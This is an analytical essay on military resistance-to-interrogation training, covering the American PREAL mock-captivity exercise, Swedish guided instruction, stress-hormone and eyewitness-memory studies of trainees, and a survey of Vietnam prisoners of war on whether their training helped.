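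The capture in *Pre-Academic Laboratory (PREAL) Operating Instructions* began with a friendly driver, an instructor playing a local, who took the trainees to a checkpoint after dark. Guards stopped the vehicle, and a liaison officer read out the rules of the exercise. The guards then hooded and handcuffed everyone and drove them to the prison for a strip search. Between interrogations they kept the trainees isolated and hooded, and for part of the time directed them only by touch. One aim was to make trainees feel how much they needed to communicate with each other. The questioning followed a set order:

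1. A crude, insulting interrogator spent five to seven minutes on basic questions, then asked them all again.
2. In a session of up to an hour, a friendly or businesslike interrogator asked about a wide range of subjects. He was collecting material to use against other members of the group.
3. A second long session was usually more hostile. The interrogator accused the trainee of lying and confronted him with contradictions. He might also make the trainee watch someone else suffer for refusing to cooperate.
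4. Guards asked the group to choose one person for early release, rejected the choice and picked someone else, usually the senior officer. They noted whether the others argued, and whether they were appointing a new leader.
5. Instructors posing as American reporters held a press conference. They began with how the trainees were being treated and moved on to their families, their training and what they had been doing in the country.

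Silence was a poor defence in this exercise. If a trainee gave only the four facts in the first interrogation, the interrogator was to ease off, reason with him until he talked and then slowly raise the pressure again. If the group refused to answer the reporters, the reporters might suggest that the trainees had been on a covert operation. The trainees therefore had to find something harmless to say, a skill that hard-line training does not teach.

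### The interrogator as teacher

The handbook calls the interrogator a "role-play instructor". He has to play a convincing enemy while watching whether the trainee is still learning. If a trainee becomes too frustrated and starts resisting poorly, the interrogator backs off and consults the controller, who runs the exercise.

According to the handbook, a trainee who faces too little pressure gets no benefit and may underestimate real captivity. If the pressure is too great, he may develop learned helplessness, the belief that nothing he does will make any difference, and finish the course less prepared than when he started.

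Swedish instructors make sure that almost everyone succeeds. They adjust the pressure so that the trainee can still use what he learned in the first week. If he gets stuck, they drop hints that lead him towards a suitable technique, while keeping up their hostile manner. Wisén and colleagues describe one soldier who could not find the right responses even with hints, and who spent more than 45 minutes in a ploy that usually took less than ten. They write that instructors guide a trainee through unless he fails completely.

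Stress inoculation depends on trainees having some success, which is unusually hard to achieve in an interrogation because a competent interrogator can defeat nearly any beginner. Without help, many trainees would mostly get practice at failing.

Trainees do not know that the instructors are helping them. If they knew, they would probably give themselves less credit for getting through. They would also be less afraid of failing, and the possibility of failure is one of the stressors. The school may find the help harder to conceal now that Wisén and colleagues have described it in an open journal.

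Trainees who succeed with help may also gain more confidence than skill. A trainee who got through because the questioner eased off at the right moment has learned that he can cope with that questioner. A captor is likely to press harder when he sees the prisoner struggling.

### The risk of learning to please the instructor

Trainees may learn to satisfy the instructor instead of resisting a captor, a further risk that seems to follow from guided success and that Wisén and colleagues do not discuss. A ploy ends well when the trainee gives the response the instructor is waiting for, and the hints point towards it. In the exercise that response is a resistance technique from the previous week's lessons, but a real interrogator is waiting for information or a signature. A trainee who has learned to search a hostile questioner's words for clues about how to end the session has practised a habit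 that would help a captor.

The American handbook gives some grounds for the same worry. It allows instructors to punish "illogical, defiant, or repetitive responses", although the hard line requires repetition. If a whole group refuses orders, the guards are to regain control and then impose a moderate punishment, so that the trainees do not think they got away with it. Instructors have good reasons to keep order among tired people in handcuffs, but the trainees may conclude that refusing together was a mistake, when in captivity it might sometimes be their best option.

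The Swedish method is defensible because the hints lead trainees to techniques they have already learned. A trainee who uses one under pressure has practised recalling it, even if a hint prompted him. He may not notice the hints, since they come as threats and hostile questions.

The worry would matter much less if trainees did equally well against a questioner who wanted them to fail. A school could test this by bringing in skilled interrogators who know nothing about the lessons and give no help, and recording what they obtain. The Swedish study did not measure how well people performed in each ploy, so it cannot settle the question.

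### Safety limits and medical supervision

Trainees at the Navy's Brunswick school needed medical clearance before they started. On the special forces course, medical staff were on standby throughout, and certified instructors supervised every activity.

*Pre-Academic Laboratory (PREAL) Operating Instructions* sets out specific safety rules. Before the exercise, trainees learned a phrase to use in a real emergency, usually "flight surgeon". An instructor who heard it asked the trainee to repeat it, then alerted the staff in charge. Guards checked every half hour that trainees in the cells were conscious, and they were never to leave a hooded person standing without support. Extra weather precautions applied below 37°F (3°C), counting wind chill, or above 90°F (32°C). Psychologists watched the instructors as well as the trainees. A coordinator stayed out of the role-play to judge it objectively.

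The handbook warns that instructors can lose control of themselves, and that tiredness, anger or frustration will distort their view of the trainee. An instructor who stops asking himself what the trainee needs has become too involved, and must correct this or end the role-play. If a trainee becomes physically combative, the instructor leaves at once and does not try to subdue him.

These precautions were necessary partly because the exercise allowed a good deal of force. Authorised instructors could slap trainees, push them against a flexible wall, pour water on them and shut them in a small box for up to 20 minutes. The handbook argues that stress inoculation does not work without physical pressure.

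The U.S. Army manual from two decades earlier was more restrictive. It ruled out torture and excessive indignities, on the grounds that people can learn to resist psychological pressure but not torture. The Swedish course gives this position some support, since stress hormones rose in two of the three groups without physical pressure during captivity. Slapping trainees therefore does not seem necessary to make them stressed enough to practise coping.

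### Release and debriefing

The American exercise had a formal ending to make clear that the role-play was over. Guards raised the American flag and lined up the trainees, still hooded, in front of the camp commandant. The guards then removed the hoods, and the commandant gave a speech that included good and bad examples of the trainees' behavior. He ordered the trainees to turn around, and the national anthem began to play. Then he congratulated them and handed them over to their liaison officer.

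The review continued in the classroom. Interrogators had recorded their observations in each trainee's folder for use in later lessons. Camera operators had filmed the main events, and the course opened with a 15- to 20-minute film in which every trainee appeared at least once. The editors were to leave out anything that would embarrass a trainee unduly or make others seriously doubt his ability to resist. This protected his standing in his unit, but it probably removed some of the most instructive mistakes.

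When the exercise comes before the lessons, trainees can connect what they hear in class with something they have just done badly, and nobody expects them to have mastered the skills already. But they face the hardest part without those skills, an order RAND advised against.

Wisén and colleagues do not describe how the Swedish school debriefs its trainees, or whether it tells them that the questioner guided them. A soldier who learns this may lose some of the confidence the exercise was meant to build, but one who is not told may expect a captor to leave him a way out.

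### What the schools keep secret

Schools publish the outline of a course but withhold the scenarios. Wisén and colleagues do not describe the ploys in detail, because future trainees are supposed to find them unfamiliar. Lieberman and colleagues left out parts of the Brunswick timetable for a similar reason. In *Understanding the POW Experience*, Lindsey (2024) reports on a Navy research psychologist who went through the training himself, but gives no specifics to avoid spoiling it for others. The psychologist shared some general lessons, including the value of being reliable to the people beside you and of keeping a sense of humour.

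Some of the secrecy is formal. Entering the Spokane site during training required security clearance and a signed non-disclosure agreement. Some trainees belonged to units with secret missions, which instructors could discuss only with people cleared to know about them.

Secrecy can also keep useful work away from the people who run the training. In the early 1970s the US Army produced a secret four-volume study of how captured soldiers should behave. Lamar and colleagues called it the most definitive account of the Army's thinking on prisoners of war, but most of it was still unused in 1974.

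## What mock interrogation does to trainees

Survival schools keep their scenarios secret, but they have let researchers measure the trainees. Since about 2000, physiologists and psychologists have taken blood and saliva samples from people in mock prison camps, tested their memories and monitored their hearts. Charles Morgan, a psychiatrist at Yale University, led much of the American work. The schools interest stress researchers because they put healthy people under far more pressure than a laboratory can, and on a fixed timetable. Most of these researchers were studying stress, so only a few recorded how well trainees resisted interrogation.

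### Heart rate, hormones and mood

Lieberman and colleagues tested a food supplement at the Navy's Brunswick school. Before each of two mock interrogations, 78 trainees ate a bar containing either a placebo or tyrosine, an amino acid the body uses to make the stress hormone norepinephrine. The supplement had little effect, but the measurements clearly show how the interrogations affect trainees.

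During the classroom week, the trainees' heart rates averaged about 80 beats a minute over four hours. They peaked at an average of 167 in the first interrogation and 174 in the second, a few hours later. Comparing peaks with an average exaggerates the change, but people in their twenties normally have to exercise hard to reach 174. After the second interrogation, the trainees' saliva contained five times as much cortisol, a stress hormone, as at a similar hour in the classroom week. The Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way of making volunteers anxious in the laboratory, doubles or triples cortisol levels.

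The trainees' mood also worsened. They rated it on a list of 65 adjectives, and by the second interrogation their scores for tension and confusion were nearly five times as high as in the classroom. Scores for depression had quadrupled, and those for vigour had fallen by almost half. Trainees who had eaten tyrosine were angrier than the others, the supplement's only effect. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that anger might help a trainee resist. It might also make him careless, and the study did not measure how well anyone resisted.

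Studies at other American schools have found similar results. Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013) report in *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* that norepinephrine and cortisol rise more during mock interrogation than during a first skydive or a first night landing on an aircraft carrier. Sex hormones fall. In a 2018 study by Szivak and colleagues, summarised by Jones and colleagues, 20 sailors and marines had more adrenaline, norepinephrine, dopamine and cortisol in their blood, and less testosterone, under stress than at the start of the course.

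The results for neuropeptide Y are less consistent. Nerve cells release this chemical along with norepinephrine, and it may keep the stress response from becoming too strong. Morgan's group became interested in it as a possible marker of coping well. Lieberman's group found in 2016 that it rose during captivity. Szivak and colleagues found no significant rise, and a day later it had dropped below its starting level.

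### Thinking during and after captivity

In the 2016 study, Lieberman's group gave 60 soldiers four mental tests before captivity and again immediately after two interrogations. Jones and colleagues report that the soldiers did worse on all four, which covered alertness, two kinds of short-term memory, and reasoning about sentences. Hunger and lack of sleep may have caused some of the decline. Wisén and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Suurd Ralph and colleagues as further evidence that captivity training affects mood, thinking and stress hormones.

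Their own Swedish trainees, however, showed no significant change in reaction time. They took three tests on a tablet the week before captivity and again straight after. In the simplest, they touched a dot as soon as it appeared. The trainees who had gone into captivity hungry and short of sleep averaged 335 milliseconds before and 350 after, while one of the rested groups averaged 359 and 360. Yet during the exercise, instructors saw trainees struggle to recall what they had learned the week before, including the soldier who was stuck for more than 45 minutes.

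Wisén and colleagues suggest that thinking recovers as soon as the stress stops. The American results fit this, because those soldiers took their tests while still in captivity. The Swedish tests may also have measured the wrong ability. Touching a dot quickly takes alertness, whereas a trainee under questioning has to remember several techniques and choose one while somebody shouts at him. People also often improve the second time they take a test, which could have hidden a small decline.

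The soldier who froze is probably more informative for resistance training than the averages, because his difficulty was in finding a technique, not in reacting quickly. Schools would learn more by testing recall during the interrogation. Wisén and colleagues point out that stopping for a test would spoil the realism, so they propose building the measurement into the scenarios.

### Remembering the interrogator

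Researchers have not directly tested how well trainees remember their own cover stories, but they have tested whether trainees can recognise their interrogator.

Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, compared high-stress with low-stress interrogations of 509 trainees. The results given here come from a summary of press coverage, the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE* (2025). A day after a high-stress interrogation, 30 percent of trainees picked the right person from a line-up, compared with 62 percent after a low-stress one. When they saw photographs one at a time, the figures were 49 and 76 percent. Trainees who were certain of their choice were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts.

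The difference is large, but other research on stress and memory is more mixed. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a review of eyewitness research, describes a meta-analysis in which stress had only a small average effect and results varied widely between studies. Many of those studies had caused modest stress. In a more frightening one, at the London Dungeon horror attraction, 75 percent of the less anxious visitors identified the right person, compared with 18 percent of the most anxious.

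Experts also disagree about how stress during an event affects memory of it. The commentary *Correcting myths about stress and memory* cites a survey in which 78 percent of researchers who study memory in general agreed that such stress improves memory, while only 32 percent of eyewitness specialists did. Both groups could be partly right, since a frightened person may clearly remember being threatened but forget the face of whoever made the threat.

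The 2013 experiment tested whether false information could change what trainees remembered. All 861 trainees had spent about half an hour alone with an interrogator in a lighted room. The interrogator made them look him in the eye and bend their knees to stay lower than he was. About 36 hours later, they answered questions about him and looked at nine photographs. None of the photographs showed an interrogator any trainee had met, and the researchers had warned the trainees that their interrogator might not be pictured.

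Trainees who had received no false information still made many mistakes, and 53 percent picked someone from the photographs. Across all groups, most trainees got the interrogator's eye colour and facial hair wrong. Those who misjudged his height or build always described him as bigger than he was. Morgan and colleagues do not know why, but it may be partly because the trainees had to look up at him.

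The researchers planted false information in three ways:

- About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher entered the trainee's cell with a photograph of a stranger and asked questions such as whether the interrogator had offered a blanket. Later, about three quarters of these 85 trainees picked the stranger as their interrogator. Only 8 percent of the control group chose him.
- Another 372 trainees answered leading questions. One asked whether the interrogator had let them make a phone call, then told them to describe the telephone. Afterwards, 98 percent accepted that there had been a telephone, against 10 percent of the control group. For a weapon, the figures were 27 and 3 percent.
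- The remaining trainees watched a film of a propaganda lecture they had all attended in the camp. When the researchers edited it to show familiar instructors carrying weapons, 51 percent said the staff at the lecture had been armed. Only 11 percent did so when the armed staff were strangers, and 5 percent when the film showed no weapons.

Some of these trainees may have been going along with the question instead of remembering something false. The 98 percent figure for the telephone looks especially suspicious because the question implied that there was one. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to interview the trainees to find out. The experiment had no low-stress group, so it can't show that fear made the trainees easier to mislead.

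Even so, the experiment reveals a weakness that a captor could use. The trainees had just taken a course in resisting exploitation, yet a photograph and a few innocent-sounding questions changed whom most of them identified. An interrogator might blur a prisoner's memory of what he has admitted by telling him what his comrades have supposedly admitted. The experiment did not test this, but schools could easily warn trainees about it.

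### Which trainees perform better

Some studies recorded how trainees behaved, and several of these measured dissociation, the feeling of being detached from oneself or one's surroundings. Trainees rate it on a questionnaire, typically after the stressful event.

Jones and colleagues summarise the largest study, by Taylor and colleagues (2014). Trained observers watched 335 US trainees in mock captivity and counted how many skills from a classified list each one showed. Trainees who reported more dissociation scored lower, whether the detachment was involuntary or deliberate and whether or not they thought it had helped. Mentally detaching from an interrogation may therefore make someone feel better without improving their performance.

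Two smaller studies by Morgan's group found the same link between dissociation and poor performance, with correlations of −0.49 and −0.51, so dissociation was associated with about a quarter of the variation in scores. A study of 19 sailors found no link. The correlations don't prove that dissociation causes poor performance, because a trainee who is doing badly may be interrogated more harshly and dissociate as a result.

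A 2006 study of 56 Norwegian naval cadets comes closest to measuring resistance. Independent experts scored how strictly the cadets followed the rules on what they could disclose and how well they controlled their body language, first in a fairly mild interrogation and later in a mock prison camp. Cadets who dissociated more did worse. Those who reported more dissociation after the mild session also reported more after the harder one, so dissociation may partly be a stable tendency that instructors could spot early.

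The American scores are harder to interpret because the list of skills is secret. In the first of Morgan's two studies, from 2001, the score reflected how interesting the interrogator found the trainee's behaviour, which was treated as a sign of mental clarity. This seems an odd measure of resistance, since a prisoner may be better off if his interrogator finds him uninteresting.

Hormone levels have not consistently predicted performance. In the 2001 study of 44 soldiers, those with a larger cortisol response did better, and so did those with more neuropeptide Y after the interrogation. In Morgan's 2004 study of 25 sailors, those with more cortisol did worse. During the classroom phase, two other small studies measured sailors' vagal tone, the influence of the vagus nerve on heart rhythm. Sailors with lower vagal tone did better in captivity, although researchers often treat high vagal tone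 as a sign of good emotional control. Jones and colleagues think small samples and repeated statistical testing could explain the conflicting hormone results.

### McCain's objection

In 1974 John McCain, a Navy pilot and future senator who had spent more than five years as a prisoner in North Vietnam, doubted that any exercise could reproduce captivity. Trainees know when the exercise will end and that nobody will hurt them badly, and they spend most of it with comrades.

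If McCain meant that trainees would not be frightened, the measurements show he was wrong. Trainees whose hearts beat 174 times a minute are taking the exercise seriously, and their mood ratings are consistent with this. The Navy interrogators in the 2013 experiment could slap trainees, punch them in the abdomen and throw them against a wall, so the trainees had some real pain to fear. In Sweden, cortisol rose in two groups that were not handled roughly. But Wisén and colleagues worry that trainees can calm themselves by remembering that it is only an exercise.

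Whether his point about comrades applies depends on the course. Navy trainees spend several hours alone in cells, and the 2002 American exercise isolated people between interrogations. Company still seems to matter. The only Swedish group whose cortisol did not rise was on a longer instructor course, and its members already knew one another. But they had also volunteered and arrived rested, so familiarity may not be the reason.

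It is much harder to dismiss the possibility that knowing the end date reduces trainees' stress. Near the end of captivity at Brunswick, trainees' cortisol was no longer significantly above its level on a classroom morning, although their mood was still worse than in the classroom. In one of the rested Swedish groups, cortisol also returned to normal late in the exercise. The prospect of release may have lowered cortisol, but so may the time since the last interrogation. Cortisol is also naturally high in the morning, which makes a rise harder to detect at Brunswick.

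Hormone levels do not measure how a trainee weighs his choices. Suppose an interrogator offers better treatment in return for a signature. A trainee who refuses expects a few more unpleasant hours, whereas a prisoner who refuses may expect years of them. Even if both are equally frightened when they decide, the trainee's refusal is weak evidence of what he would do as a prisoner. The mood questionnaire also has no question about whether trainees were thinking about how soon the exercise would end.

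The best reply to McCain is that mock captivity may reproduce fairly well the first day or two after capture, when a prisoner is confused and exhausted and faces his first interrogations, but can't reproduce the months that follow. The limit on how badly trainees can be hurt is also partly intentional, like the known limit on stress in stress inoculation. Removing it would make the exercise more like captivity, but probably worse as training.

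A strong stress response is poor evidence that mock interrogation is realistic, because very different experiences can produce one. Skydiving, for example, also raises cortisol but does not resemble interrogation. Supporters sometimes cite the size of the response anyway. Lieberman and colleagues write that the high stress at survival school indicates that it is comparable to combat, but the events they compare it with are skydiving, surgery and laboratory tests. Dissociation is also poor evidence of realism. *The Induction of Dissociative States*, a meta-analysis of ways to bring on dissociation, found large effects for both military training and gazing into a mirror.

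### From being stressed to being inoculated

Wisén and colleagues argue more carefully that stress inoculation can't work unless the training is stressful, so a school should check that it is. They measured the cortisol in trainees' saliva on an ordinary lecture day and during captivity the following week, and concluded that the exercise was stressful enough. The table gives the total cortisol across each set of samples, calculated as the area under a curve. The average change includes only trainees with both measurements.

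| Group | Lecture day | Captivity | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of food and sleep | 34.0 | 42.7 | +8.7 |
| Rested | 18.6 | 30.4 | +13.4 |
| Rested, on instructor course | 17.9 | 15.7 | −2.3 |

The group deprived of food and sleep had the highest cortisol in captivity, and Wisén and colleagues suggest that exhausting trainees beforehand might intensify the stress. The table gives little support for this. The deprived group's cortisol was already more than 80 percent above the rested group's on the lecture day, before the deprivation began. In captivity the gap was slightly smaller, because the rested group's cortisol rose by about two thirds and the deprived group's by only a quarter. The groups also differed in age and weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison can't show that deprivation reduces the response either. But these results give a school that wants more stress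 no good reason to keep trainees awake, and Wisén and colleagues warn that tired trainees may learn less.

The instructor group's results are harder to explain. Wisén and colleagues suspect an error in the group's first measurement, taken on the morning of the lecture day, because it was so low. If the true level was higher, the group's cortisol fell even further in captivity than the table shows.

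By the school's own test, the exercise was not stressful enough for these ten people. But they may have been calm because they were better prepared, which is what stress inoculation is supposed to achieve. Cortisol alone can't show whether a trainee finds the exercise too easy or has learned to cope with it, so a school that judged its course by cortisol might make the interrogations harsher because its trainees were well prepared.

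"Stressful enough" is also a low standard. Wisén and colleagues mean that cortisol rises beyond its normal daily variation, which shows that the trainees were under strain but not whether that level of strain helps them learn. The researchers were not concerned about too much stress, because they trusted the instructors to adjust it, but without scores for each interrogation they could not check the instructors' judgment.

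Grzesik-Pietrasiewicz and colleagues claim to have found signs of adaptation. They took blood from 47 Polish special forces soldiers at the most stressful point of captivity and again four weeks after the course, and compared it with blood from 17 male donors. Norepinephrine averaged 155 picograms per millilitre in captivity and 102 afterwards. They interpret the lower figure as "adaptive habituation".

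The data do not support this interpretation. The soldiers' norepinephrine in captivity was no higher than that of the male blood donors, who averaged 162. The fall from 155 to 102 was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each soldier with himself. They had no samples from before the course, so 102 may be normal for fit soldiers. They recommend taking such samples in future.

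Habituation means responding less when a stress recurs. The soldiers did not go through captivity again, so even a clear fall in stress hormones would not have shown habituation. These hormones normally drop once the stress is over, even if no one has learned anything. The study also found somewhat more dopamine a month after the course than during it. Grzesik-Pietrasiewicz and colleagues link this to recovering motivation, but they did not measure motivation, and this change was not significant within individuals either.

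A smaller hormone response the second time would not prove that the training worked. In the trial of stress training for novice pilots, people flew better without reporting less stress, and a prisoner might likewise resist well while terrified. Researchers would have to measure what trainees disclose, as the Norwegian raters did. They could run the same exercise with returning trainees and with people who had only had the classroom lessons, without telling the raters who was in which group. If the returning trainees disclosed less, they had probably learned something from their first mock captivity.

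## What people who were later captured report

Instructors can record what a trainee gives away in a mock prison, but Wisén and colleagues point out that researchers can learn how he would behave in a real one only if he is captured. The largest group of Americans who had tried to follow the Code of Conduct in captivity came home from Vietnam in early 1973. Nearly all of those who later answered a survey had attended a survival school, so they are the obvious people to ask whether training helped. But their answers are hard to interpret because there were almost no untrained respondents to compare them with.

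### The survey of 308 prisoners

North Vietnam and the Vietcong released 591 Americans, including 566 members of the armed forces, most of them officers. The following winter, 39 former prisoners who were studying at the Air War College in Alabama sent a questionnaire to everyone who had returned. It contained more than 600 multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from torture to dental pain. Lamar and colleagues helped write it and analysed the answers about the Code. Of the 308 men who replied, 203 were aircrew from the Air Force, 89 from the Navy and 13 from the Marines.

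All but three of the 308 had attended a survival school, and 237 had attended at least twice. About 70 percent said they were familiar or very familiar with the Code when they were captured. They may have overstated their familiarity, since Lamar and colleagues report that nobody in the North Vietnamese camps could recite all six articles word for word. Still, 80 percent found the Code useful for resisting throughout captivity, and 96 percent wanted every service to interpret it the same way.

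They rated the refresher training in their own squadrons less favorably. On scales between opposites such as "adequate" and "inadequate", their answers leaned towards inadequate, not pertinent, cursory and infrequent. The training gave them slightly more confidence. These ratings are weak evidence against mock captivity because they concern the refreshers, not the survival schools with their mock prisons.

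Two other questions were more directly relevant. Respondents rated how important resistance training had been for enduring captivity, and they chose between exercises of a known length and exercises that begin without warning and last an unknown time. The second question bears on McCain's complaint that trainees know when the ordeal will end. Lamar and colleagues do not report the answers to either question.

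### What they gave their captors

The worst questioning usually came before a prisoner settled into the routine of a camp. In this first phase, interrogators asked 99 percent of respondents direct questions, inflicted "significant pain" (the questionnaire's term) on 73 percent and withheld food or water from 59 percent. The table shows the percentage of all respondents who gave in.

| What the captors did | Prisoner gave information he thought important | Prisoner wrote or recorded propaganda |
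|---|---|---|
| Inflicted significant pain | 13% | 26% |
| Threatened severe punishment | 2% | 11% |
| Threatened it after an earlier punishment | Not asked | 21% |

The top row understates how well pain worked, because only 73 percent of the men suffered significant pain. If everyone who gave way to pain was in that group, just over a third of the group produced propaganda and fewer than a fifth gave important information.

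These figures look surprisingly low beside, but are compatible with, an account in *POW* (Ellis, 1983) by an Air Force pilot who spent more than five years in North Vietnamese prisons. He writes that interrogators could force most men to go beyond name, rank, service number and date of birth. A common method was to tie a man's arms behind his back until the elbows touched and then lift them over his head. Some men lasted 15 minutes and others hours. A prisoner who gave trivial or false answers under torture had gone beyond the four facts without giving anything he thought important.

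According to Ellis, newly captured men also seldom knew anything of intelligence value, and the North Vietnamese seemed to care more about making them submit. He quotes a Navy man captured near Hanoi in May 1967, whose questioners wanted to know which targets the Americans would bomb next, something only the captain of his ship knew. They tortured him with ropes four times in two and a half days, and he gave them false squadrons and the names of people who had left the Navy. The low figure for information therefore reflects what aircrew knew as well as how firmly they resisted. Propaganda is a better test of resistance because a prisoner doesn't need to know anything secret to sign a statement.

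Another question was whether the prisoner had "successfully countered exploitation efforts by furnishing unimportant information". For the first phase, 65 percent answered yes, 25 percent were not sure and 10 percent answered no. Lamar and colleagues treat those who answered no as unable to counter their captors, but the question combines a method with its result, so men who had resisted in another way, or had never tried this one, would also have had to answer no. For the regular camp routine before the autumn of 1969, only 51 percent answered yes. The method may have worked less well by then, or fewer men may have needed it.

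Lamar and colleagues' account of apologies has a similar problem. The question was whether the prisoner had written any apologies to escape further punishment. The 75 percent of respondents who, they report, found it useless to write apologies during the first phase were therefore probably men who had not written any for that purpose.

Respondents rated 14 ways of protecting vital information. The clearest result was that 79 percent called sticking to the four facts ineffective (63 percent "very" and 16 percent "fairly"). Fewer (58 percent) said the same of being so belligerent or uncooperative that the interrogator might give up. Lamar and colleagues give no percentages for the other methods, but they write that every approach with some success involved giving the interrogator some kind of information.

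The question covered only the period up to the point of significant pain, so these men were not simply reporting that torture had broken them. Ellis writes that the North Vietnamese typically responded to the hard line with torture, which suggests that the hard line failed partly because it provoked the torture it was supposed to withstand. He advises prisoners to begin by upholding the Code, keep a fallback line ready, and not languish in guilt after using it.

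This is fairly strong evidence against teaching only the hard line, at least to people whose captors may torture them, because it comes from men who had faced the same enemy and most of them agreed. But it concerns which method worked, and a man could discover that in his cell without being taught. It doesn't show whether men who had learned other methods at survival school did any better.

### What they thought of their training

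The men's opinions of their training vary a good deal. *Performance of American POWs in the Vietnam War* (Arcuri, 2005) collects many of them from interviews and memoirs. John Paul Cerak almost laughed in one interrogation because the room looked so much like the one at Fairchild, the Air Force school in Washington State. Captain Donald Spoon noticed no difference between Hanoi and his training camp until his first torture session.

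Spike Nasmyth had a worse experience with the same kind of preparation. His instructors had told him to expect a brutal interrogator followed by a friendly one. The brutal one came as predicted, and Nasmyth held on largely because he was waiting for the friendly one, who never came. He writes that this "damn near got me killed". If training works through familiarity, as some psychologists think, an inaccurate briefing can do harm, and a confident instructor may increase that harm.

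Colonel John Fer complained instead that he had known to expect isolation, threats and physical abuse but had not learned realistic ways to combat them. The Air Force's April 1969 syllabus did provide practice, with 11 hours for lessons on the Code and 37 for applying it, including a 20-hour exercise in isolation and interrogation. But Brigadier General Robinson Risner was angry that schools still did not teach the prisoners' tap code after early returnees had described it.

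Arcuri concludes that the prisoners owed their performance to character, not training. One of his examples is Brigadier General John Flynn, who commanded the prisoners' organisation in Hanoi without having attended a survival school. In *4 Vietnam POWs Share Lessons Learned*, published by the military officers' association MOAA, a former prisoner named Norrington also remembers untrained captives who distinguished themselves.

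Such examples show that some people can do without training, but training could still make a difference on average, just as a drug can help most patients even though some recover without it. Likewise, the men who praised their training can't know how they would have behaved without it.

### Why the answers cannot show an effect

A comparison between trained and untrained prisoners might have helped, but only three respondents had never been to a survival school. Even if none of the three had produced propaganda under pain, we would learn very little about the effect of training. If training had no effect, the chance of that result would be about 41 percent. If training halved the chance of producing propaganda, from 52 percent to the 26 percent in the survey, the chance of that result would still be 11 percent.

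The number without resistance training was probably higher than three, because the questionnaire counted any survival school, including the jungle school in the Philippines, which concentrated on survival and evasion. Colonel D. Dutton, one of the eight former prisoners whom Lamar and colleagues asked about their training, had attended only a school there and received no resistance training. If several dozen of the men surveyed were like him, the survey unintentionally included a comparison group without resistance training.

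It may have been impossible to connect each man's training with his conduct in captivity. The men recorded their service, school and year of training on one answer sheet, and what they had given their captors on others. The printed numbers matched the front of each sheet with its back but did not identify the respondent, so the connection was lost unless somebody kept each man's eight sheets together. Lamar and colleagues report the results on conduct only for all the services combined.

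The respondents were also judging their own conduct, and the letter that came with the survey was from Flynn, their former commander. They had less reason to fear prosecution, because the Department of Defense had decided not to prosecute breaches of the Code and had dropped the charges that some former prisoners had filed against others (Sommercamp, 1973, *Article III of the Code of Conduct*). The survey was also anonymous, but respondents could still have preferred a kinder version of their own past, particularly when they had to decide for themselves whether what they had revealed was important. Some were describing interrogations from nearly ten years earlier, whereas the trainees in the misinformation experiment had made serious mistakes after a day and a half.

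The survey could not include prisoners who died, and it isn't obvious which way their absence distorts the results. Lamar and colleagues mention a man who tried to kill himself out of guilt at failing to live up to the Code, and who later died in captivity. Arcuri repeats Risner's account of a prisoner who starved himself until he was too weak to write propaganda and too emaciated for the North Vietnamese to show to visitors, and who also died. The survey is therefore missing some of the men who suffered most for giving in and some who went furthest in resisting.

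The survey also misses nearly half of those who came back, since its 308 respondents amount to 54 percent of the 566 military prisoners released in 1973. Vietnam War 50th (2019), an American commemoration programme, gives a higher total of 684 prisoners who returned alive, including 332 from the Air Force. On that count, about 61 percent of the Air Force's former prisoners replied. The survey has no answers from Army soldiers, who were mostly held in South Vietnam and Cambodia, where conditions were different. Men who were ashamed of their conduct may have been less likely to reply, but so may men who wanted to forget.

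The aircrew who replied were not typical service members. According to earlier research cited by Arcuri, most of the Vietnam prisoners were officers and college graduates whom the services had selected carefully. Training may be more useful to an 18-year-old conscript who has never thought about captivity, or less useful because he has fewer skills to build on.

The date of capture also matters, because North Vietnam began treating prisoners much better in the autumn of 1969. After that, 70 percent of respondents never suffered significant pain during the regular routine, and another 22 percent rarely did. Of the men captured earlier, 22 percent had suffered it more than occasionally during the same routine. A pilot who took a newer course in 1970 and was captured in 1971 might seem to have resisted better simply because nobody tortured him.

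Lamar and colleagues exaggerate one part of this improvement by comparing the 73 percent who had suffered significant pain in the first phase with the 22 percent who suffered it more than occasionally later. The first figure includes men who had suffered it only once, so the figures are not comparable. The improvement after 1969 is still clear, because the questions about the regular routine used the same scale for both periods.

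### The Navy and the Air Force

In the same prisons, the North Vietnamese questioned Navy men who had learned the hard line and Air Force men who had also learned other methods at Stead. This resembles a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher divide people into groups.

In a July 1973 memorandum quoted by Lamar and colleagues, Vice Admiral D. H. Bagley wrote that Navy and Air Force prisoners had responded differently enough that a separate Navy review was desirable. In the quoted sentence, he did not say which service's prisoners had done better.

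The groups overlapped much more than they appear to. Arcuri reports that many Navy aviators also attended Air Force schools, where they heard a doctrine that contradicted their own service's. Some Air Force prisoners had never been to Stead and knew only the hard line. Comparing the services would therefore mean comparing two mixed groups, which tends to hide any effect of the teaching.

On 8 July 1964, four weeks before North Vietnam captured its first American pilot, the Department of Defense ordered all the services to train people uniformly. In the text, which Sommercamp reproduces, the department told instructors that once a man could no longer resist answering, anything more he revealed was "entirely on his own responsibility". According to Arcuri, the directive barred the services from officially teaching fallback resistance and forced the Air Force to change what it taught, at least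 for a time. But the officer who learned about cover stories at Stead did so in 1965, after the ban, so it may not have reached every classroom.

Even the hard line, as written, was less strict than its name suggests. Under the directive, a prisoner who claimed to be ignorant, or unable to think or understand, was still keeping to the four facts. A Navy pilot who played stupid and an Air Force pilot who pretended to have a bad memory were doing much the same thing, even if their instructors called it by different names.

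Any comparison would also have to focus on the first interrogations, because once prisoners made contact with one another, they shared advice and senior officers set common rules. A Navy man could then learn fallback resistance from an Air Force man. The comparison would be valid only if both services had faced equally harsh questioning. With only 203 Air Force and 89 Navy respondents, a researcher could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 20 percent of one group producing propaganda and 36 percent of the other.

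A comparison within the Navy would be cleaner. Navy instructors interrogated only the trainees they caught during the evasion exercise. Commander James Bell, another of the eight former prisoners, wasn't caught, so he went to war without having faced an interrogator. The trainees who were caught had heard the same lessons, and luck presumably had a lot to do with who got away. If those who were caught later resisted better than men like Bell, mock interrogation would be a plausible reason. But good evaders may differ from poor ones in other ways, and there were so few Navy prisoners that only a very large effect would show up.

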